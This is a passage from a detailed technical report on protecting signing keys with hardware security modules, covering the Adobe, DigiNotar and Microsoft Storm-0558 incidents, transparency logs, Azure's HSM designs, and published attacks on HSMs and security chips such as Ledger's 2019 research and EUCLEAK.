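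The number of malicious files is disputed. In an update to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012), the security company F-Secure put the number above 5,000. The next day, however, *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012) on F-Secure's own blog agreed with Adobe that the signed files came from a single source, and reported that none had turned up among F-Secure's customers.

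### What the HSMs did achieve

According to The Next Web, Adobe shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving one of the malicious tools. If the key was still only in the HSM, the intruder could not sign anything after that. A thief with a copy of the key could have kept signing, as attackers did with a Microsoft token-signing key in 2023.

Stopping new signatures was especially valuable because revocation worked poorly. On 4 October Adobe revoked its certificate for all code signed after 10 July and issued updates signed with a new one. But a reader's comment under Esler's post quotes Adobe as saying that, in its tests, Windows still ran the malicious tools after the certificate was marked as untrusted. If the intruder had copied the key, they could have kept signing new files for such machines.

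At DigiNotar, too, the last known false certificates date from 20 July, before the intruder lost access. But the false certificate for Google had been created on 10 July and was valid for two years, so shutting the intruder out did not stop its use in August.

### Approval by several people

The HSM can check approvals itself. It stores the public keys of, say, three approvers and requires signatures from any two. Each approver examines the file on a separate machine, computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a personal smartcard. The HSM signs only if the approved hash matches the one submitted for signing, so an intruder who controls only the build server can't get a signature on an unapproved file.

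This would have stopped both attacks if the approvers examined the files themselves. If they approve whatever hash the build server displays, the intruder can show them the hash of a different file. Adobe's temporary replacement system had people check offline that every file was genuine Adobe software.

If a company signs 100 files a day and two people each spend five minutes approving every file, approval takes almost 17 hours of staff time a day. A login service that signs a thousand tokens a second can't use human approval. It can require approval from a second automated system, but an intruder who takes over both systems can again sign anything.

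### Limits on number, time and value

Unmitigated Risk mentions rate limits and time-of-day restrictions as rules that a company can run as code inside some HSMs. A rate limit would have slowed the DigiNotar intruder, who created 198 certificates on one server in four hours. But it would hardly have protected Gmail users, since one certificate was enough to attack them. It would have been useless at Adobe, where the attacker signed only three files in two days.

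A rule that allowed signing only during office hours would have done better, if only by luck. The Adobe files were signed after 8 p.m. in California, and 283 of the 531 DigiNotar certificates, including the Google one, date from Sunday, 10 July 2011. But the other 248 date from a Monday afternoon and a Wednesday morning, when the rule would have allowed signing, and an intruder who knows the rule can wait for office hours.

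Both kinds of limit can also block legitimate signing. A certificate authority may have to replace thousands of certificates overnight after a fault, and an intruder can deliberately use up the quota so that nobody can sign an urgent fix. Someone therefore needs the power to override the limit, which makes that person's credentials a target.

Sometimes limiting the value a key can approve matters more than limiting how often it can sign. In March 2026 an attacker got into the AWS KMS environment of Resolv, a cryptocurrency project. Resolv's key approved the creation of tokens meant to be worth a dollar each. Halborn, a security firm, reports that the attacker deposited between $100,000 and $200,000 and created 80 million tokens. According to CertiK, another security firm, this took two transactions about two hours apart, too few for most rate limits to catch. CertiK writes that the attacker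 gained access to the private key, which could mean copying it or only using it. TechNadu's *Resolv DeFi Breach Results in $24.5 Million Theft* cites an analysis that attributes the theft to the lack of a maximum amount. A signing device would need to read the transaction itself to enforce a maximum.

### Counters inside the device

An HSM can count its signatures and report the total in a signed statement. If the counter stands at 50,531 and the certificate authority has approved 50,000 certificates, 531 signatures are unaccounted for. An intruder on the server can delete logs but can't lower the HSM's count.

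The count doesn't show which signatures are false. For that the device can keep a running hash of everything it signs. When it signs its i-th message, with hash zᵢ, it replaces the stored value hᵢ₋₁ with

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, zᵢ)

The full list of hashes can be stored anywhere. An auditor recomputes the chain from the list and compares the result with the value in the device. The two differ if any entry is missing or altered. With such a chain, Fox-IT could have found the total and identified which of DigiNotar's older certificates were genuine, since a backdated copy has a different hash and appears later in the list.

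Neither method prevents a false signature, and both require the device to update its permanent memory with every signature. Möller (2025), in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, estimates that the flash memory of a small USB security device can take almost 200 million updates. It would last about 60 years at one update every ten seconds, but less than two and a half days at a thousand signatures a second. The device could save the counter only once per thousand signatures and skip ahead after a power failure, but the auditor would then have to accept unexplained gaps of up to a thousand.

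### Public logs of signatures

The owner of a key can also publish a log of every signature, so that outsiders can look for false ones. Chrome has required this for new website certificates since 2018. If such a log had existed in 2011, Google could have seen the false certificate weeks before the attack on Iranian users.

A log like this has to prove that it contains an entry without sending the whole list. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d,

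root = Hash(Hash(a, b), Hash(c, d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and Hash(a, b), and anyone can recompute the root. A proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The operator could still cheat by showing the victim one version of the log and the public another. To guard against this, Sigsum, the log system Möller works with, has independent witnesses sign each root after checking that the new log extends the old one. An attacker would need the keys of the log and of several witnesses to fake a convincing proof.

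Public logging doesn't stop an attack, and it helps only if someone watches the log and if the software that checks signatures rejects unlogged ones. Much existing software accepts them. Secure Boot, for example, which checks the programs that start a PC, accepts any valid signature from a trusted key. The signing service also has to wait for the log and its witnesses before releasing anything.

### A device that signs only what is public

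For older software, Möller puts the check into the signing device. His prototype runs on the Tillitis TKey, an open-source USB device with 128 KiB of working memory that runs small programs. The prototype signs a file only if it comes with proof that the file is already in a public Sigsum log. Secure Boot could then accept an ordinary signature, and everyone could still see what had been signed.

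The device computes its private key from its own secret and the rules it enforces:

program secret = Hash(device secret, program)

private key = Derive(program secret, signature type, authorised submitters, log policy)

The log policy lists the logs and witnesses that the device trusts. An intruder who changes the policy or loads a program that lacks the check gets a different private key, whose signatures nobody accepts.

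To sign a release, a developer first signs the file with an authorised submitter key and sends the hash to the log. The device receives the file and the proof, recomputes the hashes, checks the witnesses' signatures against the policy, and signs. If Adobe had used this system, an intruder who also controlled a submitter key could still have signed the malicious tools. But the log would have contained entries that matched no Adobe release, and Adobe could have noticed them within minutes. In reality, Adobe's announcement came about two months after the signatures.

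One ECDSA signature takes about 15 seconds, so a device can produce at most about 5,760 a day. That may be enough for a firmware maker, but a busy web server needs more than that in a minute. The prototype also lacks RSA support, which Möller says would help with Secure Boot keys. The private key depends on both the program and the device, so fixing a bug in the program changes the key, and if the device breaks, the key is lost. The owner would have to get the public keys of spare devices accepted in advance.

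A second prototype protects the log's own signing key. It stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if given proof that the log has grown without changing earlier entries. This takes about 0.7 seconds and prevents an intruder on the log server from signing two conflicting versions. The prototype needs permanent storage, which in October 2025 was available only in a prototype of the next TKey model. Möller acknowledges that someone with physical access could still make the device sign a conflicting version by restoring an old copy of the flash memory.

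## Microsoft's stolen token-signing key and the system that replaced it

As far as anyone knows, the private keys at DigiNotar and Adobe never left their HSMs. In 2023, however, intruders had a copy of a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so they could sign tokens on their own machines whenever they liked. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security experts from industry, reconstructs the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group of spies with ties to the Chinese government.

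The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### How a consumer key opened enterprise mail

Microsoft runs one login system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and another, now called Entra ID, for companies and governments. Each system signs tokens with its own keys. The stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, belonged to the system for personal accounts and should have worked only there.

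A mail server checks a token's signature using the matching public key from a list that Microsoft publishes. It must also check that the key belongs to the login system responsible for the account. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the keys of its consumer and enterprise login systems in one list, because customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. Its software library checked the signature but not which system the key belonged to. According to Microsoft, the mail developers who adopted the combined list in 2022 assumed that the library checked both. From then on, a token signed with a consumer key could open enterprise mail.

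The Board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account. A correct check would have protected the 22 organisations but not the personal accounts, because the key was valid for those.

Microsoft's login system had no record of the forged tokens because it had not issued them. The State Department saw anomalies in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert its analysts had written to detect unusual mailbox access went off several times, and the department contacted Microsoft. The alert used a log that came with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the first access to its data. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and recognised the forged tokens on 26 June. The search became easier after Microsoft withdrew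 the key, because its own system no longer signed with it and anyone still using it had to be an intruder.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Key rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, so that a stolen copy eventually stops working. A login service must first add the new public key to its published list, then wait until every application has fetched the updated list before signing with the new private key. The old public key has to stay on the list until the last token signed with the old private key expires.

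If applications fetch the list once a day and tokens last an hour, the service can remove the old key after 25 hours, though some applications may keep accepting it for another day, until they fetch the list again. If the service starts using the new key too early, it locks out users of every application that still has the old list. If it never removes the old public key, applications will keep accepting tokens that a thief forges with the stolen key.

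Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise keys, but its staff rotated the consumer keys manually and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, they stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of their active keys. The 2016 key had been due to retire in March 2021 but was still valid more than two years later.

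### How the key was taken

In September 2023, Microsoft said the intruders had most probably stolen the key from the crash dump described earlier, though it had no logs of the theft. It said staff had moved the dump from the isolated signing network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, where the intruders reached it through an engineer's account. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected its public explanation on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would do so.

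There is better evidence for an earlier break-in. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using the account of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft acquired Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the acquisition. Once inside, the group looked at documents about identity systems, but the Board found no direct evidence connecting this break-in to the stolen key.

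Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that the intruders had a quantum computer that could break it and that an insider copied it when it was created. By the time of the Board's report in March 2024, it had confirmed none of them. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key left the signing environment through an operational error and that the intruders found it in the debugging system. How the key was taken remains unknown, and in April 2025 Microsoft was still writing about the routes it suspected the group had used.

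### The replacement

Microsoft could not determine how the key leaked, so it had to protect against several possible causes. Microsoft's *Secure Identities*, a paper on the new design, explains that in 2016 an engineer created the key from a secure workstation and transferred the private key to encrypted storage. At each manual step, someone could have saved a copy in the wrong place. In the new system, software creates, distributes and deletes the keys without anyone handling them.

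The keys are stored in Azure Managed HSM, a cloud service that gives each customer its own partitions in a cluster of HSMs. The program that signs tokens runs in confidential virtual machines, and the design rules out backups and automatic crash dumps of the signing environment. Microsoft also planned to replace each key at least once every four weeks and to watch for forged tokens.

If Storm-0558 copied the key in the summer of 2021, rotating keys every four weeks would have made the copy useless by that autumn, long before the 2023 attack. Rotation does less against a thief who uses a key immediately, and almost nothing against one with lasting access, who can copy each new key.

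### Whether the key leaves the HSM

The key almost certainly leaves the HSM for signing, although Microsoft does not state this outright. According to its paper, the HSM protects keys in storage, and the confidential virtual machine protects them in memory while they are in use. If the HSM did the signing, the virtual machine would have no private key in its memory to protect.

Azure's HSM services allow a key to leave the HSM. *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation* (Russinovich, 2024) describes two options for a program that needs a key. The program can send every request over the network to the HSM or, if the key's policy permits, have the HSM release the key into the program's own environment. For a confidential virtual machine, the release presumably depends on attestation, as when AWS KMS releases a data key to an enclave. Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer,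 acknowledges that a released key may have less protection than Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 requires. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, and Level 3 requires strong resistance to tampering.

Microsoft's claim in *Secure Identities* that HSM storage makes accidental or deliberate access to stored keys "impossible" is too strong, since researchers have broken into a certified HSM. The larger problem is that guarding the stored copy does not protect the copy in the signing program's memory while the key is in use. A crash dump of the kind Microsoft suspected contains that memory.

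Other parts of the design have to protect against such a dump. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory, so a dump made by the host would be unreadable. But the operating system inside the virtual machine can normally read the signing program's memory, so an intruder who controls that operating system could copy the key. Anyone who obtained a dump made inside the virtual machine could also copy it, which is why the ban on crash dumps matters. Researchers with physical access to servers have also defeated the protection of confidential virtual machines.

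In its paper, Microsoft justifies rotating keys every four weeks partly by the possibility that an error could let a key leave secure storage. The design makes theft harder and a stolen key less useful, which is a reasonable goal, but it does not make theft impossible.

### Progress from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the token-signing keys of both login systems to HSMs, with automatic rotation. It also used virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that hides part of a machine's memory from the rest of the operating system. Microsoft reported that by April 2025 the consumer signing service was running in confidential virtual machines and the enterprise service was being moved to them. It reported that about 95 per cent of the enterprise signing machines had moved by November 2025.

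An intruder needs to break into only one of the remaining 5 per cent of machines if they sign with the same keys as the others.

Microsoft also worked on the flaw in the mail system, which had checked tokens incompletely. In April 2025 Microsoft's standard library checked 90 per cent of the enterprise tokens used by the company's own applications, and by November it checked more than 94 per cent. These figures count tokens rather than applications, and the 2023 attack on enterprise mail needed only one application with an incomplete check. Microsoft also aimed to divide the work among more keys, so that each stolen key would give access to less, and by November it had done this for many types of key.

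The overview of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives of the company's security programme as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. These numbers are Microsoft's own measurements, and the overview gives no separate figure for signing keys.

### Why a login service strains a central HSM

Microsoft could avoid putting the private key in a virtual machine by having the central HSM sign every token. Each login would then have to wait for a request to cross the network and a signature to come back. Suppose a service signs 10,000 tokens a second and each request takes 5 milliseconds, including the journey. At any moment,

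10,000 × 0.005 = 50

requests are under way. An HSM can work on only so many at once. Han, Yun and colleagues, in *Scalable and Secure Virtualization of HSM with ScaleTrust*, found that the card they tested reached its limit at about 16 simultaneous requests. Further requests would mostly wait in a queue, which makes every login slower.

A cloud provider may also limit how much of a shared HSM one customer can use. Customers of Microsoft's Key Vault share a pool of HSMs, and *Azure Key Vault service limits* lists a maximum for each vault of 2,000 requests in ten seconds with a 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM, or 250 with a 4,096-bit key. One subscription can use at most five times the limit of a single vault. With 2,048-bit keys that is 1,000 requests a second, so the service in the example would need ten subscriptions.

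Managed HSM has no such quota, though Microsoft tells customers to treat its benchmark figures as an inherent limit of the service. Newer hardware can be much faster than the card Han and colleagues used. Microsoft says a single recent adapter from Marvell, which supplies the hardware for several Azure HSM services, can perform more than a million operations a second. It does not name the algorithm, which heavily affects the speed.

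A company of Microsoft's size could probably buy enough HSM capacity, but every login would still incur the delay, and all the servers would share a point of failure. If the HSM cluster or the network in front of it stopped working, no server could issue a token, and users would be locked out of every service that requires one. A server with its own copy of the key could keep signing during such a failure. In the presentation *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Kelly, a Microsoft hardware architect, calls central HSMs difficult to scale and impractical for some workloads.

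### ScaleTrust: many customers on one HSM

Han and colleagues tried to make a central HSM serve more customers without requiring them to trust the cloud provider. In their system, ScaleTrust, the HSM stores each customer's private key encrypted, and only the customer has the key that decrypts it. To sign something, the customer sends that decryption key to the HSM through an encrypted channel. The HSM decrypts the private key, signs with it, and erases the decrypted copy.

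An enclave on the server passes commands to the HSM but never handles a readable private key, so a leak from the enclave would not expose one. The enclave also compares the HSM's log with the commands it passed on. An extra command in the log means that someone else, such as a dishonest administrator, has used the HSM. This comparison detects misuse only after it happens, so an insider may still be able to use or export a private key while it is readable inside the HSM.

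The researchers compared ScaleTrust with the same HSM used directly. Ninety-five per cent of requests finished within the delay shown in the table.

| Task | Fewer requests per second | Longer delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing for encrypted web connections | 11.9% | 39.0% |
| Signing login tokens | 10.2% | 31.1% |
| Creating database keys | 55.1% | 128.2% |
| Encrypting customers' keys | 59.7% | 173.3% |

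The HSM can sign faster by recovering a private key once and using it for a batch of, say, 100 signatures before erasing it. Larger batches are faster but leave the key readable for longer. The test machines were next to each other and connected by a fast cable, so the measurements don't include the delays of a large data-centre network. The researchers also had only one HSM and used it to simulate the second device that should check the logs.

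ScaleTrust saves the most money when there are many customers who each sign rarely. Han and colleagues estimate the cost of serving 100,000 customers with one RSA key each. A high-end HSM costs $36,000 and has about 100 separate partitions, so giving every customer a partition would take 1,000 devices and cost $36 million. ScaleTrust would need five devices, which would cost $180,000.

That estimate is based only on storage space. If all 100,000 customers signed once a second, each of the five devices would have to produce 20,000 signatures a second. The card used in the experiments, a smaller model, handled at most about 1,000 requests a second. A busy login service would gain little from ScaleTrust, because it has few keys and uses them constantly.

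### A small HSM in every server

Microsoft's solution is the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip it began building into new servers in 2025. The permanent copy of a key can stay in a central HSM while the chip holds a working copy. Programs on the server send requests to the chip rather than over the network, and each new server adds signing capacity.

Kelly shows a chip with dedicated circuits for AES and public-key operations, processor cores that control them, and sensors that detect tampering. Russinovich adds that the hardware gives each workload its own partition of the chip, and that programs can use the keys in their partition but cannot read them.

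According to Microsoft, the chip encrypts and decrypts with AES, and signs and decrypts with RSA keys of 2,048 to 4,096 bits. It also signs with ECDSA and agrees on shared secrets using the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521. AWS KMS offers Ed25519, Bitcoin's curve secp256k1 and post-quantum signatures, none of which Microsoft lists for its chip.

The same documentation gives no figure for how many keys the chip can hold. Capacity varies widely among other HSMs. Microsoft limits Azure Cloud HSM, a separate service that customers administer themselves, to 3,200 keys. The card that Han and colleagues tested had about 2 MB of key storage, enough for 1,581 RSA keys of 2,048 bits or 10,035 keys on the curve P-256. A login service needs only a few signing keys, but a company that hosts websites for thousands of customers could run out of space.

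Keys in the chip are lost when the virtual machine reboots, so the machine has to reload them from wherever the permanent copies are. If the central HSM fails, machines that are already running can continue to sign, but a restarted machine cannot get its key back until the fault is fixed. The central HSM now handles one transfer per restart instead of every signature, but a power failure that restarts thousands of machines together could still overload it.

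Customers cannot yet use the chip with confidential virtual machines. The documentation limits it to ordinary virtual machines with checks on the software they start. These must run Windows on certain AMD servers and have at least eight virtual processor cores. Microsoft built the chip to support TDISP, a standard for connecting devices securely to confidential virtual machines, and Russinovich had announced the chip for both kinds of machine. For now, customers have to choose between hiding the whole program from the host and keeping the private key out of the program's memory.

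A login service that signed with such a chip would have no private key in its memory for a crash dump to expose. An intruder who took over the service could still use the key to sign a token for any user, but only while they had access. By contrast, Storm-0558 could forge tokens without access to the signing system.

### Microsoft's claims and outside checks

Microsoft describes the chip's certification inconsistently. It calls the chip validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 in an article on the history of Azure's HSMs, but only "engineered to meet" that level in its 2026 announcement of the chip's open-source release. The difference matters because validation requires an accredited laboratory to test the device and a government programme to accept the results. Customers are safer relying on the weaker wording until they have found the certificate.

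With the 2026 announcement, Microsoft also published the chip's firmware, the software that runs inside it, for others to examine, and said it would release the driver and supporting software. It published an audit report too, from OCP SAFE, a programme in which outside firms review the security of data-centre hardware. The announcement does not summarise the auditors' findings. In it, Microsoft says the chip's design "eliminates entire classes" of attacks that steal keys from memory or software, but does not attribute this claim to the audit.

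Researchers can search published firmware for mistakes, such as a command that exports a key it should protect. To confirm that a particular server runs the same firmware, a customer has to check the chip's attestation. The release Microsoft described covers firmware and software but not the circuits, so these checks could miss a fault or a deliberate weakness in the silicon.

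## Breaking into a certified HSM: the Ledger attack of 2019 and later flaws

A central HSM and a small one in every server share a weakness, since both rely on the maker's software inside the device to refuse harmful requests. In August 2019, two researchers from Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, explained at the Black Hat security conference how they had extracted every key from an HSM without a password. The device was a server card, also sold as a network appliance, and was certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

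Major banks and large cloud providers use the manufacturer's HSMs, according to the talk's abstract (InfoconDB, 2019). Ledger did not name the manufacturer. Surdhar (2019), writing for Entrust, which sells competing HSMs, stated in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger. This makes Thales/Gemalto the likely manufacturer.

### From a compromised host to every key

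*Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* by Bedrune and Campana describes an attack that starts on a host the attacker already controls. The attacker can send commands to the HSM card but has no credentials for it. Many real intruders would also have stolen credentials from a program on the host.

The researchers prepared the attack on an HSM they had full access to. They used its support for custom modules to install debugging tools, then sent it commands with randomly altered bytes and watched for crashes. They found 14 memory corruption flaws. In these flaws, the software read or wrote outside the space reserved for some data, or treated one kind of data as another. One flaw let a logged-in user read parts of the device's memory. Another let an attacker run their own code inside the HSM without logging in.

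The device had few defences against such mistakes. Its operating system kernel dated from 2009, and every program on it ran with full rights. Ordinary computers have long made memory corruption harder to exploit, for instance by loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run data as code. Aumasson, who has worked with three HSM models, warns that an HSM may lack both protections. The command set was also surprisingly large. PKCS#11 has about 70 functions, but the HSM accepted some 250 variants of algorithms for them, including several for telephone networks and banks, and each variant adds code that can contain a mistake.

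Once the researchers could run code in the HSM, they could bypass its export rules because they controlled the software that enforced them. They copied the whole flash memory and the key that encrypted its secrets, then decrypted everything on another machine. The HSM had separate partitions with their own users, but it encrypted the secrets of all partitions with the same key, so one intrusion exposed every user's keys.

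The researchers could also make the change permanent. The HSM checked that a firmware update had a valid signature but not that the signature came from the manufacturer, so they could install altered firmware. Their backdoor let genuine updates through and then reinstalled itself. It also made the random number generator predictable, so an owner who suspected a theft and generated new keys on the same device would have got keys the attacker could work out.

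In a blog post with the same title as the talk, Ledger (2019) says the manufacturer worked closely with its team and fixed the flaws in a firmware update. But according to the slides, an attacker might reinstall an older, vulnerable version, and the device has no secure boot to detect altered firmware. An update also doesn't clean a device that already contains such a backdoor. An owner with good reason to suspect one would have to replace both the card and the keys.

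The HSM still gave far more protection than a key file. Understanding the firmware alone took a few weeks of specialist work. But the finished attack was a single program that anyone who controlled a host could have run. Outsiders seldom look for such flaws first, because HSMs are kept in guarded rooms and are expensive. Bedrune and Campana quote prices from $9,500 to $29,500 for three models.

### Extracting a key with permitted commands

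Some attacks on HSMs need no programming mistake. PKCS#11 has two settings that restrict key export. A key marked "sensitive" cannot leave the device in readable form, but it may leave wrapped (encrypted) under another key, which owners need for making backups or moving keys between devices. A key with "extractable" turned off cannot leave even when wrapped. A sensitive key counts as non-extractable in the usual sense of the word, yet two permitted commands can reveal it.

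Suppose T is the sensitive key and W is a wrapping key in the same HSM. The attacker first asks the HSM to wrap T under W, and then asks it to decrypt the result with W as if it were an ordinary message:

c = Wrap(W, T)

T = Decrypt(W, c)

The HSM returns T in readable form because it cannot detect that the message contains a key. Both commands are legitimate, but the HSM should not allow W to both wrap keys and decrypt data. The attacker needs a valid login, so the attack lets someone who can already misuse a key steal it.

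Clulow described weaknesses of this kind in 2003. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues tested 17 commercial smartcards and USB tokens with a program that worked out each device's rules and searched for command sequences that would reveal a key. Nine were vulnerable. The other eight were not, because they offered so few functions, which also made them less useful. Data-centre HSMs have had similar problems. Bedrune and Campana cite a 2015 report from the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini that SafeNet's HSMs enabled a weak PKCS#11 mechanism by default, which allowed users to extract keys.

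The simplest protection is to switch off "extractable" for every key that never has to leave the HSM. Where wrapping is necessary, no key should have permission both to wrap and to decrypt. Users must also not be able to change these permissions later or load a second copy of W with different ones. PKCS#11 can also restrict a key so that only wrapping keys an administrator has approved can wrap it.

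Separating the permissions does not help if the HSM will wrap a strong key under a weak one. DES, an obsolete cipher that many HSMs kept for old banking systems, has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. A machine that tries a trillion a second needs at most 20 hours to find the right one and unwrap the strong key, so the owner has to disable old ciphers too. Aumasson recommends custom code that checks the settings of every key and stops if any is too permissive. Cloud HSMs don't allow custom code, and they give customers limited control over the PKCS#11 settings.

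### What a FIPS certificate covers

The device Ledger attacked had passed its FIPS tests, and the attack did not contradict that result. According to Bedrune and Campana's summary of FIPS 140-2, Level 1 requires an approved algorithm and no particular physical protection, and Level 2 adds seals or coatings that reveal tampering. Level 3 devices must detect and respond to attempts at physical access, and Level 4 is for devices in unprotected places. Higher levels therefore mostly add protection against physical attacks such as drilling and probing, whereas Ledger attacked through the command interface.

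FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from two international standards, according to the 2019 notice in the Federal Register. Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on certification, says FIPS 140-3 keeps the four security levels and adds side-channel tests at the higher ones.

The unsigned article *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), on the blog 808bits, lists what laboratories check besides tamper resistance: that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys and tests itself when it starts. None of these checks requires the laboratory to search for malformed commands that crash the device. The certificate also does not cover the program that calls the HSM, its access rules or the people who hold the operator cards, which are the parts DigiNotar's intruder went through.

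Even within that scope there are exceptions. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic software applies only "when operated in approved mode", which restricts the module to approved algorithms and settings. The certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside, and its record marks physical and side-channel protection as not applicable. 808bits reports one vendor employee's estimate that over 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch approved mode off. That figure is hearsay, but a buyer who does so is no longer using the configuration the laboratory tested.

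A certificate also applies to an exact firmware version, so an owner who installs an urgent security fix may be running uncertified firmware until the new version passes. Full validation can take many months. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, came out in April 2025, and its FIPS module received its certificate about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). A small fix may pass faster, but until it does, a customer whose contract requires certified firmware has to choose between staying certified and installing the fix.

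### EUCLEAK and the Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, tests resistance to attack more directly. The manufacturer lists the threats its product should withstand, and a laboratory then tries to break the product's defenses. This testing has five levels, AVA_VAN 1 to 5. At level 4 the testers act as attackers of moderate ability, and at level 5 as highly capable ones. For security chips, they also look for side channels. The evaluation does not cover threats that the manufacturer left off the list.

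EUCLEAK, made public in September 2024, was a side channel in chips that had passed at these upper levels. Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab found it in the ECDSA code that Infineon supplies with its security chips. Each ECDSA signature requires k⁻¹, the inverse of the secret one-time number k. Infineon's code computed the inverse with Euclid's method, a series of divisions whose number depends on k. With the small modulus 13, for example, the method takes two divisions for k = 3 and five for k = 8. The chip's electromagnetic emissions showed how long the steps took.

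To hide k, the chip multiplied it by a random 32-bit number before computing the inverse, as Roche explains in *EUCLEAK*, so the timing revealed the product instead of k. But a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The right value reveals k, which an attacker can use to calculate the private key.

An attacker needed the device in hand and had to observe it with an electromagnetic probe and an oscilloscope while it signed. Press reports at the time put the cost of the equipment at about $11,000. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) adds that the attacker may need further knowledge. Yubico makes the YubiKey, a small USB device for logging in, and the YubiHSM 2, an inexpensive HSM. The advisory warns that the flaw may affect both signing and attestation on the YubiHSM 2. Someone who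 extracted the attestation key could use it to attest falsely that a key made on a laptop came from the HSM.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the first firmware versions without the flaw were 5.7.0 for the YubiKey 5 and 2.4.0 for the YubiHSM 2. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), a report on the security firm NCC Group's attempt to repeat the attack, says Infineon fixed its library quickly. But YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates, so owners of older ones had to replace them, avoid ECDSA or accept the risk. The risk was small for most people, because a thief who wanted to copy the key unnoticed would have had to borrow the device, open it and return it looking untouched.

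EUCLEAK casts more doubt on certification than Ledger's attack does, because evaluators were supposed to check for side channels. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024) quotes the research paper's estimate that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time the chips and the faulty code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN 5 for the others. These probably amounted to fewer than 80 independent searches, since an evaluation of a new chip often reuses results from an earlier one. The evaluations may have caught many other flaws, but even the highest AVA_VAN level doesn't prove that a chip has no exploitable side channel.

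### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change that day. The change did not make the HSMs concerned less secure. NIST still supports buying and using them for existing systems, but US agencies should no longer choose them for new ones.

Many replacements were not ready. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under FIPS 140-3 review in July and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud providers to either switch to a module still awaiting its certificate or keep using a historical one, and to record either choice as a risk. A US subsidiary of Thales announced only that month what ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* describes as the first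 US-made HSMs certified at Level 3 of the new standard.

Customers who also need post-quantum algorithms have even less choice. Hurst found that by December 2026, 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-DSA or the key-agreement method ML-KEM, and only six of the 23 were for HSMs.

### Entrust's nShield flaws of 2025

Entrust, whose employee had commented on Ledger's attack in 2019, published an advisory about its own nShield HSMs in August 2025. The affected models are network appliances, small servers that each contain the actual HSM on a card. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker could open the appliance without visible traces by removing the tamper label and screws undamaged. The flaw's severity score of 9.1 out of 10 seems high for an attack that requires a screwdriver and unsupervised access to the device.

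An attacker who got that far could permanently alter the firmware of a board that manages the chassis, and so influence how the appliance starts, according to *CVE-2025-59694* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The appliance's disk was also unencrypted, so an attacker with sufficient rights could read and change its contents, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59701*.

Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) says the testers who found the problems did not reach the HSM card or its keys, and that the flaws do not let anyone run unauthorised code on the card. Entrust had received no reports of real attacks. Firmware versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 contain the fixes, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-59705* (2025), and new units have them installed.

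If Entrust is right, the card still protected the keys after the box around it had failed. But an attacker who controls the appliance's server may be able to send commands to the card, the same access Ledger's researchers started with, and the keys' security then depends on the card's own software. Entrust also says customers should keep these HSMs in physically secure places. That helps once the appliance is in a locked room, but less while it is in transit, when an intact tamper label may be the owner's only evidence that nobody has opened it.

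## Trusted platform modules: ROCA, TPM-Fail and virtual TPMs in the cloud

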